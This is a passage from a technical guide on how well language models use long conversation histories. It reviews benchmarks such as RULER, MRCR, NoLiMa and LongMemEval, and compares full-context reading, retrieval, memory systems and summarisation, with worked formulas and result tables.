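For their own tests, they wrote eight needles for each of two questions, all of which answer the question but overlap with it to different degrees. They measured this overlap as the cosine similarity between embeddings (1 means the two lists of numbers point in the same direction), averaged over five embedding models. Similarity ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the question about writing advice and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the question about search technology. On short inputs, the stronger models found even the least similar needles. As the filler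 grew, accuracy fell faster on the less similar needles. Each question and needle stayed the same as the filler grew, so the difficulty of the pair cannot explain the decline.

The wording of test questions affects scores on long histories. Annotators who write questions while looking at the evidence tend to borrow its vocabulary, which makes the passage easier for the model to find than if the question came from a real user, who has forgotten the exact words or never knew the remark was relevant.

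### Chroma's test on chat histories

Hong and colleagues also tested the models on conversation records. They used 306 LongMemEval-S questions that involved updated facts, time or information from several sessions, after discarding 38 that were ambiguous or unanswerable. Each model answered every question twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders more than 99% of the time.

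Every model did much better on the short version. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer when unsure, as Sonnet 4 did with the tomato saplings. Letting models reason before answering raised accuracy on both versions, but the gap remained.

Chroma sells a retrieval database, so it benefits commercially from finding that models read long inputs badly. But it published its code and data, and the direction of its result agrees with NoLiMa and with the academic work on small models described next. The comparison does overstate the benefit of retrieval, because people had labelled and hand-corrected the 300-token excerpts, whereas a working search step would sometimes miss the passage. The experiment measures how much the irrelevant text lowered the models' scores, and a search product would recover only part of that loss.

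### Evidence needed after a stretch of reasoning

Sometimes a model has to work something out before it can look for the evidence it needs. To judge whether a dose is safe, for example, it may first have to infer that the drug's safety depends on kidney function, and only then find the latest kidney test. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) tested this in *RecaLLM* by giving models lists of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, in which each numbered key was paired with a random string of characters. In the direct version, the prompt named the key and asked for its string. In the other version, the prompt contained a maths problem whose solution was the key.

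| Model | Direct, 4K–32K | After maths, 4K–32K | Direct, 64K–128K | After maths, 64K–128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 27.1% | 25.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% | 33.0% | 33.8% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.2% | 47.6% | 43.2% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 72.9% | 53.4% | 37.0% | 14.9% |

The models usually solved the maths correctly, so arithmetic errors do not explain the losses. Whitecross and Rahimi took 200 cases per model and length in which the maths was right, stopped the model as it began to look up the string, and inserted the correct key exactly as it appears in the list. The model then had only to copy what came next. Llama-3.1-8B did this correctly only 40.7% of the time on the shorter lists, about half its direct score. In one printed example, Qwen3-8B works out the key 2880, recites more than 250 keys from the list and then invents a string.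 When the researchers supply the key and its place in the list, the model invents the same wrong string.

They call this effect "lost-in-thought" and suspect that the model's own reasoning, which is full of related numbers, acts as a distractor. That is plausible but unproven. The 2.2% score at the longest lengths is also low partly because Llama attempted the lookup in only 60.7% of the cases where it had solved the maths.

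Their remedy supports the view that copying is the weak point. They trained models to mark the start of a quotation, and the software then allows only tokens that continue a string already in the text. On similar questions, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 23.0% to 97.6% with short inputs and from 7.5% to 86.3% with long ones. The training texts were no longer than 10,000 tokens. All of these models have only seven or eight billion parameters, so the size of the losses doesn't carry over to leading systems.

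Larger models had trouble with a related task in *Context Is Not Comprehension* (Pan and Williams, 2025). The paper starts with nested arithmetic problems, such as finding the largest of several numbers, one of which is the sum of two others, and hides each problem in a story of about 10,000 tokens. For instance, a character logs one crate and later two more, and labels the total "Daily Cell Intake". The story never states that the total is three, and a later scene compares the named quantity with something else.

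Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 100% of the bare problems but 55.3% of the same problems in story form. DeepSeek V3 fell from 93.7% to 25.1%. Pan and Williams also list a score of 86.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of finding one item among eight similar ones at 8,000 tokens, so being able to locate information was evidently not enough to solve the story problems. The design may exaggerate the drop, because the rules forbade the models to write out their working, which a real evaluator would normally allow, and because language models wrote and checked the stories, so some may be ambiguous.

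### Effective context length

A model's *effective context length* is the longest input at which it keeps a set level of accuracy. The calculation takes scores at several lengths and a threshold:

effective length = the longest tested length at which the score, there and at every shorter length, is at or above the threshold

The idea became widely known through *RULER*, a 2024 benchmark from Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia. Its 13 tasks go beyond finding a single needle and include finding several needles, following chains of variables and picking out the most frequent words. The threshold was 85.6%, the score of the small Llama 2-7B model at 4,000 tokens. All the models tested were advertised with windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half met the threshold at that length.

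Whitecross and Rahimi print newer RULER scores, from which the effective lengths below follow:

| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Effective length at 80% | At 85% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 93.5 | 89.8 | 85.6 | 78.6 | 42.2 | 32K | 32K | 8K |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.0 | 86.8 | 86.1 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 66.8 | 32K | 16K | 4K |
| ProLong-8B | 92.3 | 86.0 | 73.7 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 46.8 | 8K | 8K | 4K |
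| Qwen2.5-7B after RecaLLM training | 98.8 | 96.7 | 95.8 | 93.1 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 128K | 64K | 32K |

ProLong-8B can accept 512,000 tokens, but at a threshold of 85% its effective length is 8,000. It is Llama-3.1-8B trained further on long texts, and it does worse than the original at every length except 128,000. The prompt may partly explain this, since Whitecross and Rahimi ran all the models with instructions designed for their own.

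The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of model. Raising it from 80% to 90% cuts Qwen2.5-7B's effective length from 32,000 tokens to 4,000. Evaluators can reduce these jumps by interpolating between tested lengths. For example, Qwen scores 86.1 at 16,000 tokens and 82.3 at 32,000, so with an 85% threshold, linear interpolation puts its effective length near 20,600.

A fixed threshold also penalises a model that finds the task hard at any length. NoLiMa instead uses 85% of the model's own score on short text. For GPT-4o that threshold is 0.85 × 99.3, or 84.4%. The model scores 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, so its effective length on NoLiMa is under 32,000 tokens, despite a window of 128,000. On Kamradt's original test it would have a much greater effective length, so the number means little without the task it was measured on. For a test about a person's motives, the relevant effective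 length is the one measured on indirect evidence.

### Current error rates

Most of the recent long-context scores for leading models come from MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), which tests whether a model can tell similar items apart. The model receives a long conversation in which the user repeatedly makes the same request, such as for a poem on one subject, and must reproduce the reply to a particular one, say the sixth. The score measures how closely the output matches the right reply, so a wrong choice can earn partial credit. In the eight-needle version, which has eight such requests, choosing a reply at random would earn at least 12.5% on average.

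Scores on this test have risen quickly. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* reproduces figures that Anthropic released early in 2026 for inputs of one million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%, which is hardly better than chance, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 25.9%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 78.3%. OpenAI reports that by the autumn GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on inputs between 512,000 and one million tokens.

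Anthropic has used GraphWalks, a test built on a long list of links between nodes with random names. In the "parents" task, the model lists every node that links to a given one. In the harder breadth-first task, it starts at one node and follows the links outwards, so each lookup depends on the previous one. Agentpedia gives the results for Claude Mythos 5 from Anthropic's system card as F1 scores, which penalise both missing and wrongly included nodes.

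| Model | Test | Shorter input | Longer input | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR, eight needles | 100.0% (256K–512K) | 96.3% (512K–1M) | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR, eight needles | 91.5% (256K–512K) | 73.8% (512K–1M) | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MRCR, eight needles | 84.9% (128K–256K) | 26.3% (1M) | CodingFleet |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, breadth-first | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) | Agentpedia |
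| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, breadth-first | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) | Agentpedia |

At a threshold of 85%, GPT-5.6 Sol has an effective length of about 512,000 tokens on MRCR, roughly half of its window, while GPT-6 Astra's extends to the top of the tested range. OpenAI reports the best score at any reasoning effort, so users may get worse results at lower settings. The fall in GraphWalks scores is harder to interpret because, as Hong and colleagues point out, a longer input means a larger graph and therefore a harder task. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the parents task at one million tokens, which suggests that it still finds individual links reliably and loses most of its points when it has to follow a chain of them.

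Leading models now make almost no errors of this explicit kind at about 25,000 tokens, the length of a 100,000-character English record. Aigazine describes GPT-5.2 as near-perfect on shorter inputs and GPT-5.1 as slipping only beyond 64,000 tokens, and GPT-6 Astra makes no errors on MRCR at more than ten times the length. Small open models make many more errors. On RULER, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B get 10 to 18% of the points wrong between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. They get 4 to 8% wrong even at 4,000 tokens, so the longer text adds about six to ten percentage points of error. An evaluator who runs a cheap local model to protect patients' privacy can expect an error of at least that size.

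At several hundred thousand tokens, the best models lose between none and about 15% of the points on these tests, and near one million tokens they lose between 4% and about 30%. The prompts in these tests specify exactly what to find. NoLiMa, on which GPT-4o lost thirty points at 32,000 tokens, and the 2025 tests of arithmetic in stories have results from older models, but their tasks are closer to inferring a preference from a passing remark. A perfect MRCR score is therefore weak evidence that a model would catch the remark about night shifts.

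A newer version of a model can also read less well than its predecessor. CodingFleet lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 32.2% on eight-needle MRCR at one million tokens, against 76% for Opus 4.6. The compilation has flaws (the 26.3% is attributed to Gemini 3.1 Pro in the text and to Gemini 3 Deep Think in the table), but a gap of more than forty points is too large to ignore. Anyone who changes models partway through a study should rerun a reading test at the length of their own histories before comparing scores.

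## Retrieval: fetching parts of the history

Because models misread long inputs, many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches the history and sends the model only a few passages. The model can't use anything the search misses.

### The pipeline step by step

Suppose the night-shift worker from the first section wrote, "The hospital has moved me to nights until June. I get home about eight," and later asked, "Can you suggest a morning routine?" A retrieval system splits the history into pieces, scores them, chooses some and passes those to the model. It can lose the remark, or part of its meaning, at any of these four steps.

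The system first splits the history into passages, such as sentences, messages, whole sessions or blocks of a fixed number of tokens. If it splits by sentence, "I get home about eight" becomes a separate passage, and nothing in it shows that the user means eight in the morning. Splitting also removes titles, dates and speakers unless the system copies them onto every passage. Banerjee and colleagues measured this effect with questions that identified a scientific paper only by an author's surname or by two or three words of its title. A paragraph seldom repeats its paper's title. When they attached the title to each paragraph before indexing it, the share of questions with all their evidence in the top ten results rose from 43.5% to 61.0%.

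The best passage size varies between tests. In *MemOps* (2026), a benchmark of how systems update and use what they remember, retrieving whole sessions clearly beat retrieving single turns, because a single turn lacks the neighbouring messages that explain a change. Smaller passages did better in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where a model answered 78.0% of LongMemEval-S questions correctly from ten single messages and 63.8% from ten pairs of a user message and its reply, although the pairs contained more text.

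Next, the system scores every passage against the request. The classic method, BM25, compares words:

score = Σ idf(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

The sum runs over the words t of the request. Here f is the number of times t occurs in the passage, idf(t) is a weight that is larger for rarer words, L is the passage's length divided by the average length, and k₁ and b are constants, often 1.5 and 0.75. A word missing from the passage has f = 0 and adds nothing. The morning-routine request and the night-shift message share no words, so the message scores zero.

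Embedding search ranks passages by cosine similarity to the request instead. It can match "nights" with "late shift", but similarity mostly reflects topic, so a message about a friend's morning yoga class would probably outrank the one about the hospital. Some systems merge the two rankings by scoring each passage 1/(60 + its position) on each list and adding the two scores. A passage ranked fifth on both lists scores 2/65, or 0.031, and beats one ranked first on one list and thirtieth on the other, which scores 1/61 + 1/90, or 0.028. Merging doesn't help a passage that ranks low on both lists, as the night-shift message would.

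Whether BM25 or embeddings work better depends on the material. In *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026), the open model Qwen3-32B answered questions about agents' past work. It scored 46.1% with BM25 and 36.5% with embeddings, perhaps because agent logs contain many exact names that a word search can match. It scored 65.0% with the long record itself in its input.

The third step keeps the k highest-scoring passages, or as many as fit a token budget. The passage ranked k + 1 is dropped even if it scored almost as high as the one above it. With Zhou and colleagues' token budgets, the system adds passages in rank order and stops at the first one that doesn't fit, so one long passage can exclude several short ones ranked below it.

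Finally, the system puts the chosen passages into the prompt. If it leaves them in rank order without dates, the model can't identify the newer of two conflicting passages.

### Evidence that does not resemble the request

*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that depend on an earlier remark but have nothing obvious in common with it. In one example, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither message mentions almonds. The model could make the connection, but the search chooses passages before the model reads anything, and the allergy message may not be among them.

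The benchmark has 125 tasks. Each contains a personal fact, a direct question about that fact, and an indirect request whose proper answer depends on it. The researchers placed the fact in the middle of a LongMemEval-S conversation, followed it with 38 more sessions, and then posed the question and the request. GPT-5-mini wrote the answers.

| What the model received | Direct question | Indirect request |
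|---|---|---|
| The fact itself | not tested | 84.0% |
| Best plain retrieval | 97.6% | 16.0% |
| Best of six memory systems | 96.8% | 14.4% |
| A profile of up to 200 lines, always in the prompt | 98.4% | 68.8% |

The systems had stored the facts and could produce them when asked directly, but on the indirect requests they passed the relevant fact to the model in only 0.8% to 12.0% of cases. A more powerful embedding model raised these rates by a few points. An agent that could search up to fifteen times per request did no better than the others, since each search still began from the wording of the request. If a user asks about lilies as a table decoration, for example, the agent needs to search for whether the user keeps a cat, and it will only think to do so if it first recalls that many lilies are poisonous to cats.

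These figures describe the hardest cases. The researchers discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact resembled the request, so the results don't show how common such requests are. In *PRAGMA* (2026), a benchmark of personal guidance that does not select for extreme cases, requests that overlapped less with their evidence had lower retrieval scores, but the correlation was only about −0.2.

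*CUE-Mem* (2026) tests passing cues in conversations that include images. The best memory systems averaged 38.5 with one answering model and 41.9 with another, against 80.8 and 78.4 when the models received the evidence directly. People who read the full histories as text scored 82.8, so the questions were answerable. On questions where the right response was to decline, the systems did better when the cues were implicit, because a system that finds nothing usually declines. For one model, mean accuracy on these questions rose from 63.2 to 97.2. Averaging them with the other questions therefore hides some of the accuracy lost when a search fails.

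### Finding any passage and finding every passage

Suppose a question needs three passages and the search finds each with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Then

P(all three) = 0.8³ ≈ 0.51  and  P(at least one) = 1 − 0.2³ ≈ 0.99

A developer could truthfully report that the search finds relevant evidence for 99% of such questions, while about half of them reach the model incomplete. Real searches are rarely independent, since a precisely worded question helps to find all its passages at once, but the gap between the two measures is large in practice too. Banerjee and colleagues searched 609 news articles for 2,255 questions that each needed two to four facts:

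| Passages kept | At least one needed fact | All needed facts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 19% |
| 50 | 98% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 71% |

On the questions that required chaining facts together, the top ten passages contained all the necessary evidence only 8% of the time. Partial evidence can be worse than none, because a model that receives only the outdated part is likely to answer wrongly, while a model that receives no evidence might decline to answer.

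How good retrieval looks depends on the mix of questions. *OmniMemBench* (2026) compares retrieval with full histories on conversations that include sound and video. On simple factual lookups, plain retrieval scored 0.980 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the full history scored 0.816. On summary questions, retrieval scored 0.205 and Gemini 0.642. Gemini scored higher overall, 0.750 to 0.594, but a benchmark with mostly lookups would have reversed that result.

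### Answers with line citations

Banerjee and colleagues use line citations to catch lucky guesses, in a method they call *evidence-based generation*. They number every line of the input and ask the model for an answer with its supporting lines, or "NA" if the text contains no answer. They score the answer and the citations, and also compute a joint measure that requires a correct answer and a citation of every annotated line.

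They tested ten proprietary and three open models, though not every model on every dataset. Two of the four datasets run from 10,000 to 1 million characters. In the first, the surrounding text is all short invented facts, and each question requires two lines, such as one saying that Himalaya Inc. launched a device called FitBand and another saying that the company is based in Mumbai. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of these questions correctly at every length. The second adapts NoLiMa, with questions like the one about the vegan and the brandade. When asked for citations at 1 million characters, Gemini 3 Flash answered 94% correctly, GPT-5 88% and the open model GLM-5.2 25%. Each of these figures rests on only 16 trials, so a single answer changes it by about six points.

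The researchers used a sample of 50 of the news questions to compare reading a long text with retrieval. The percentages below come from prompts that included a request for citations.

| Condition and score | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text, answer correct | 86 | 82 | 78 |
| 10 retrieved passages, answer correct | 60 | 48 | 44 |
| 200 retrieved passages, answer correct | 76 | 74 | 66 |
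| Long text, answer and all citations correct | 28 | 8 | 28 |
| 10 retrieved passages, answer and all citations correct | 26 | 22 | 14 |

The gap of 26 to 34 points between the long text and ten passages does not measure the effect of retrieval alone, because the two conditions used different sets of articles. The long text contained every article with needed evidence plus 20 others, about 241,000 characters in total, while the retrieval system had to search all 609 articles. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave a matched test on these articles to future work. Giving the model the whole collection would not have been a fair comparison either, since its 1.2 million tokens exceed even a million-token window.

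Their questions about scientific papers do use a matched pool of eleven papers. On 38 answerable questions, each of five models scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it read all eleven papers than when it used the better of two retrieval methods. However, the retrieval methods gave the models only three paragraphs. With retrieval, the models also refused 21% to 39% of the answerable questions, against 13% to 18% with the full papers. On twelve further questions that had no answer in the paper, the extra refusals were often right, and the overall averages were nearly equal.

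The joint scores need some caution because news articles often repeat a fact, so a model may cite a valid line that the annotators did not mark. Asking for citations also changes the answers. On the long news texts, Sonnet 4.5 rose from 68% to 82% correct when it had to cite, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 75% to 54%. A low joint score can therefore reflect trouble with the citation format as well as poor use of evidence.

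### Memory systems against the raw history

Many products have a model rewrite the conversation as facts, notes or summaries, then search those instead of the original messages. Zhou and colleagues call this *explicit memory*. They compared six such systems with searching the original messages. One open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, built the memories and answered the questions, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers.

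| What the model received | LongMemEval-S | BEAM, shortest conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history, up to 100,000 tokens | 22.2 | 24.4 |
| Original messages, weaker embedding model | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| Original messages, stronger embedding model | 78.0 | 56.0 |
| LightMem | 64.0 | 51.5 |
| HyperMem | 61.8 | 40.1 |
| Mem0 | 57.0 | 42.7 |
| MemoryBank | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| A-Mem | 47.4 | 33.5 |
| SimpleMem | 46.4 | 29.0 |

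LightMem appears to have a small advantage over the weaker embedding model on LongMemEval-S, but it trails the stronger one by 14 points, so a developer can make a memory system look useful by choosing a poor baseline. Zhou and colleagues then tested every approach with the same eight search methods and eight size limits, and the original messages still did best overall. The memory systems helped most clearly on questions that the history cannot answer, and they also helped very small answering models.

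To find where the memory systems lost information, the researchers skipped the search and gave the model the stored items that came from the annotated evidence in BEAM. The model then scored 77.7 with the original messages and about the same with MemoryBank (79.5) and A-Mem (78.8), so these two systems had kept the needed information, but their best scores with a real search were about 21 or 22 points lower. With Mem0 (59.1) and HyperMem (55.0), the model scored lower because these systems had already lost information when they wrote the memory.

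The low whole-history scores of 22.2 and 24.4 do not show that full histories are useless. The cap removed only the oldest part of the longer histories, roughly an eighth of a typical LongMemEval-S record, which cannot explain a loss of more than fifty points. The answering model is a more likely cause, but Zhou and colleagues did not test the whole history with a stronger one. *JustMem* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did so on the same benchmark with GPT-4.1 mini, and *ZenBrain* (2026) reports results for GPT-4o mini.

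| Answering model | Whole history | Retrieved material | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 19.2% | 57.4% | Akinrele and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.2% | 78.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| GLM-4 | 38.0% | 27.4–31.0% | Akinrele and colleagues |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 47.7% | *ZenBrain* |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 77.2% | 67.9% | Chen, Wang and colleagues |

The prompts, search methods and graders differ from row to row, so small differences mean little, but a spread of 58 points in the whole-history column is hard to attribute to grading. Model size doesn't fully explain the spread either. In *BioMem*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave the same Qwen3-30B-A3B complete histories of medical conversations, and it scored 80.0 on questions about one session and 81.6 on questions about several. Plain retrieval scored 77.0 and 72.8. In a measured subset, the histories had a median length of 48,000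 tokens, about half the length of the LongMemEval-S histories the model received. The model may read 50,000 tokens well and 100,000 badly, though the questions also differ.

### The right passages and the wrong answer

*BioMem* also reports whether each system retrieved none, some or all of the memories needed to answer 325 questions from the medical conversations. When systems retrieved all of them, 70% of answers were perfect with plain retrieval, 76% with LightMem, 78% with Mem0 and 89% with A-Mem. With the full conversation, 94% were perfect. Li, Xiao and colleagues warn that the retrieval groups contain different questions, so the comparison does not prove that complete retrieval caused the better answers.

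A stored memory can also be wrong by the time the system retrieves it. A-Mem rewrites its notes as new material arrives. On records used to predict opioid overdoses, the share of its notes containing claims unsupported by the original record grew from 12% to 44%. A search may therefore find the right note but return a false claim.

*UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) tests longer answers, such as plans and summaries that draw on several sessions. Its 1,717 tasks cover learning support, personal finance, mental wellness, fitness and company filings, with histories of 80,000 to 220,000 tokens. A model first writes a reference answer from the evidence alone, which counts as 10 out of 10, and two other models grade each system's answer against it. A score of 6 or below means a clear loss that would matter to the user. Even when the search had found at least 80% of the evidence sessions,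 53% of the mental-wellness answers and 29% of those about company filings scored 6 or below. Up to a fifth of the evidence sessions could still be missing, so some of these low scores may reflect missing evidence rather than poor use of it.

In a controlled experiment from the same study, Qing and colleagues supplied all the evidence every time and added growing numbers of unneeded sessions, some similar to the evidence and some on unrelated subjects. When the added sessions were similar to the evidence, three Qwen models lost a quarter of the reference quality after about two were added. At ten added sessions, similar ones lowered scores by 8 to 19 points more than unrelated ones on a 100-point scale, and the smallest model lost the most.

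The drop in score from adding the first few sessions is probably exaggerated. The starting point was a light paraphrase of the reference answer, so it was almost certain to get the top score. Adding any session to the prompt makes the model write a different plan, and a grader who compares that plan with a single reference may mark it down even if it is just as good. This problem affects similar and unrelated sessions alike, so the difference between them avoids it.

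### What the combined score reveals about the model

The access formula from the first section shows how little a combined score settles. With ten retrieved passages, GPT-5 answered 60% of the 50 news questions correctly, though the search had delivered all the needed facts for only 28%. If it was right 86% of the time with complete evidence, as it was on the long texts, then its accuracy x without complete evidence follows from

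0.28 × 0.86 + 0.72 × x = 0.60, so x ≈ 0.50

The model would then have correctly answered half of the questions for which it received incomplete evidence, presumably by using the evidence it did have, prior knowledge or lucky guesses on questions with few possible answers. Assuming a different accuracy with complete evidence gives a different x, and the 60% alone is not enough to tell which assumption is right.

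The combined score can also be higher or lower than the model's score with the whole history. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 56 points higher with retrieval than with the whole history on LongMemEval-S, while GPT-4.1 mini scored nine points lower.

Giving several models the same passages is a fair test of how well they use short excerpts, but it can hide differences in how well they read long text. In *MINTEval* (2026), a benchmark of long records with many similar and changing facts, the gap between a weaker and a stronger answering model was largest when they were given the full record and fairly small when both used retrieval or a memory system.

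Changing the delivery method can even reverse a ranking of models. Akinrele and colleagues ran four models on LongMemEval with several delivery methods. With a combined method, Mistral came first at 57.6%, ahead of Qwen at 45.4% and GLM-4 at 43.8%. With the full history, GLM-4 came first and Mistral last. Anyone who publishes such a ranking should therefore name the delivery method beside each model and report how often the model received all the evidence.

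## Summaries and compaction

A summary can cover every month of a record, unlike a handful of retrieved passages, but it may omit the sentence needed to answer a question.

### One dialogue in four shortened forms

Suppose a user called Nadia talks to an assistant for three weeks, mostly about recipes and her CV. On 3 March she mentions that she has given up coffee, "except on Sundays at my dad's". On 10 March she writes, "I'm taking the job in Leeds. I start on 14 April." On 24 March she writes, "I've turned Leeds down. I told my sister it was the money, but it paid £4,000 more than I earn now." An evaluator then asks the assistant why she turned the job down. She never gives the reason, but she rules out pay, and the best clue is her weekly visits to her father.

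A system can summarise the whole history at once, or summarise each week as it ends and merge the result into the previous summary. The second method is common while a conversation is still running. Some systems extract separate facts, and others fill in notes under fixed headings. The shortened texts below are invented.

| Form | Text that replaces the dialogue | Effect on the question |
|---|---|---|
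| One summary | Nadia wanted recipes and help with her CV. She gave up coffee and decided against a job in Leeds. | No clue to the reason |
| Summary of summaries | Nadia likes cooking and avoids coffee. She turned down a job over pay. | Her excuse now looks like the reason |
| Extracted facts | Does not drink coffee. Accepted a job in Leeds, starting 14 April. Turned down a job in Leeds. | The start date survives, but the order of the two decisions does not |
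| Structured notes | Work: declined Leeds offer on 24 March, £4,000 above current pay. Habits: no coffee. Family: one sister. | Pay is an unlikely reason, but no other is visible |

A better prompt would improve any of these texts, but none mentions the father, because he came up only in an aside about coffee and nobody had yet asked about the job.

### Why details go first

A summariser limited to ten lines has to select them before it sees the later questions. It may favour a line about recipes, which dozens of messages support, over a start date that appears in only one. Numbers and dates can't be paraphrased loosely, so the summary either copies them or loses them. An exception such as "except on Sundays" is easy to drop because it takes extra words and barely changes the general statement. Retractions are harder still, because the summariser has to detect that a new message cancels an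 old line and then remove that line.

An measured the loss by planting single facts in 50-turn conversations, compressing each conversation at turn 40 and then asking about the facts. Answers matched the planted wording exactly in 14.0% of cases when the system kept summaries and in 91.0% when it retrieved the original text. Exact matching penalises good paraphrases, but summaries scored only 19.0% even on a looser measure that accepts close matches.

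Summarising can replace an unusual detail with a more common one, leaving no visible gap. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First Class Objects*, scattered 20 unusual project decisions through an 88-turn conversation, such as a retry limit of seven where three is usual. They then repeatedly summarised the conversation and added more work. The decisions drifted towards the usual values. An evaluator who asks for the retry limit may get a confident "three" and blame the model's reasoning rather than the summary.

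Repeated summarising also compounds small losses. If each rewrite keeps a detail with probability 0.9, the detail survives ten rewrites with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) traces one such loss in a running summary written by GPT-6 Luna. A user's favourite skincare brand appeared at word 136 of 340 after session 8, and at word 1,164 of 1,255 after session 30. The summary then outgrew its word limit, the system cut the excess from the end, and the brand was gone by session 35. After session 50, the only remaining line about skincare concerned the user's niece, so a model asked about the user's own taste would find a distractor and no evidence.

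### Verbatim passages against extracted facts

An also compared stored text with extracted facts in a single system, changing only what it stores. One version keeps the conversation verbatim, in overlapping passages of 512 characters. In the other, GPT-4o mini reads 40 turns at a time and writes *artefacts*, short records of a set type (a decision, a reminder, a personal attribute), each with a supporting quotation. In both versions, a search by words and embeddings picks 30 items, and a small model re-ranks them against the question and keeps 15. GPT-4o then answers the question, and GPT-4o mini grades the answer. The grades agreed with human labels on 95 of 100 sampled questions.

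An's experiments used LongMemEval-S and LoCoMo, a set of ten machine-written conversations that average 294 turns and about 26,000 tokens. The LoCoMo scores below cover 699 questions.

| What GPT-4o received | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| Verbatim passages | 43.9% | 67.4% |
| Verbatim passages and artefacts together | 42.5% | 64.6% |
| Artefacts | 28.0% | 45.4% |
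| Running summary and the latest five turns | 5.7% | not tested |
| Latest five turns | 5.0% | 11.8% |

The 60.6% comes from LongMemEval's developers, who used a different grader. GPT-4o scored 2.3% on LoCoMo with no conversation text, so the running summary added about three points.

The artefacts are shorter than the passages, so the model received less text with them. An therefore raised the number of artefacts from 15 to 60, but this gained only one or two points on each benchmark. Passage length explains more of the gap. Storing single verbatim sentences instead of passages lowered the score by 6.6 points in a batch where the whole gap was 16.3 points, and An attributes most of the rest to lost wording. An also examined 58 questions that only the verbatim version got right. In 29% of them, no artefact contained the fact. In another 40%, the fact was only in a raw-text field that the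 extractor had never turned into an artefact. The artefact system was An's own, so a comparison rigged against it is unlikely.

Artefacts did better than passages in two situations. On 446 LoCoMo questions whose answers are not in the conversation, the model correctly declined 15.0% of the time with artefacts and 6.5% with passages. On invented conversations in which every planted fact fits one of the artefact types, the pass rate was 81.0% with artefacts and about 25% with passages. A developer who tests a memory system only on planted facts could therefore choose the design that does worse on ordinary conversation.

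Summaries seem to fare better when the evidence is recent. *AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) measured how often the top five stored items covered the turn needed to answer a question. Across three datasets, summaries averaged 0.556 and a search of the original turns averaged 0.792. On LoCoMo, where the needed turn is many sessions back, summaries scored at most 0.005 and the search 0.573, so summaries must have averaged above 0.8 on the other two datasets. This measure overrates summaries, because a summary counts as covering the right turn even if it omits the detail the question asks about.

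### Shrinking a memory that already exists

An's comparison concerns the step from conversation to memory. Kim, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *MEMREFINE*, start with a finished memory M and reduce it to a fixed share ρ of its size. Their ideal is the smaller memory M′ that does best on the worst question q that anybody might ask:

maximise over M′ the minimum over q of U(q, M′), with size(M′) ≤ ρ × size(M)

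U is the quality of the answer. Nobody can compute this ideal because the questions do not exist yet, but it implies that a system can safely delete only information that is redundant or not useful. MemRefine approximates the ideal by repeatedly taking the two most similar entries and using a model to choose whether to delete one, merge them or keep both, until the memory is small enough or no pairs remain.

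Kim and colleagues tested it on two memory systems from the previous section, A-MEM and Mem0. The LoCoMo figures are F1 scores for word overlap with the reference answer, and the LongMemEval-S figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Memory and test | Full size | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM, LoCoMo | 40.1 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 38.4 | 36.3 |
| A-MEM, conversations ten times longer | 20.5 | 20.3 | 20.1 | 19.2 | 17.8 | 16.6 |
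| Mem0, LoCoMo | 28.3 | 28.9 | 27.7 | 27.6 | 26.9 | 25.1 |
| A-MEM, LongMemEval-S | 58.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.3 | 55.0 |
| Mem0, LongMemEval-S | 51.7 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 48.3 | 45.0 | 40.0 |

A-MEM's LoCoMo score fell by about one point when its memory was halved. With 30% of the memory left, it lost a tenth of its score on LoCoMo and a fifth on the longer conversations. The LongMemEval-S rows are based on 60 questions, so one answer changes a score by 1.7 points, and only Mem0's drop at the smallest memory sizes looks larger than noise.

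These small losses are consistent with An's large ones, because the "full size" column already reflects every omission the system made when it first wrote the memory. An found that a copy of Mem0's extraction method scored about 22 points below verbatim passages, and a table that starts from Mem0's finished memory cannot show that loss.

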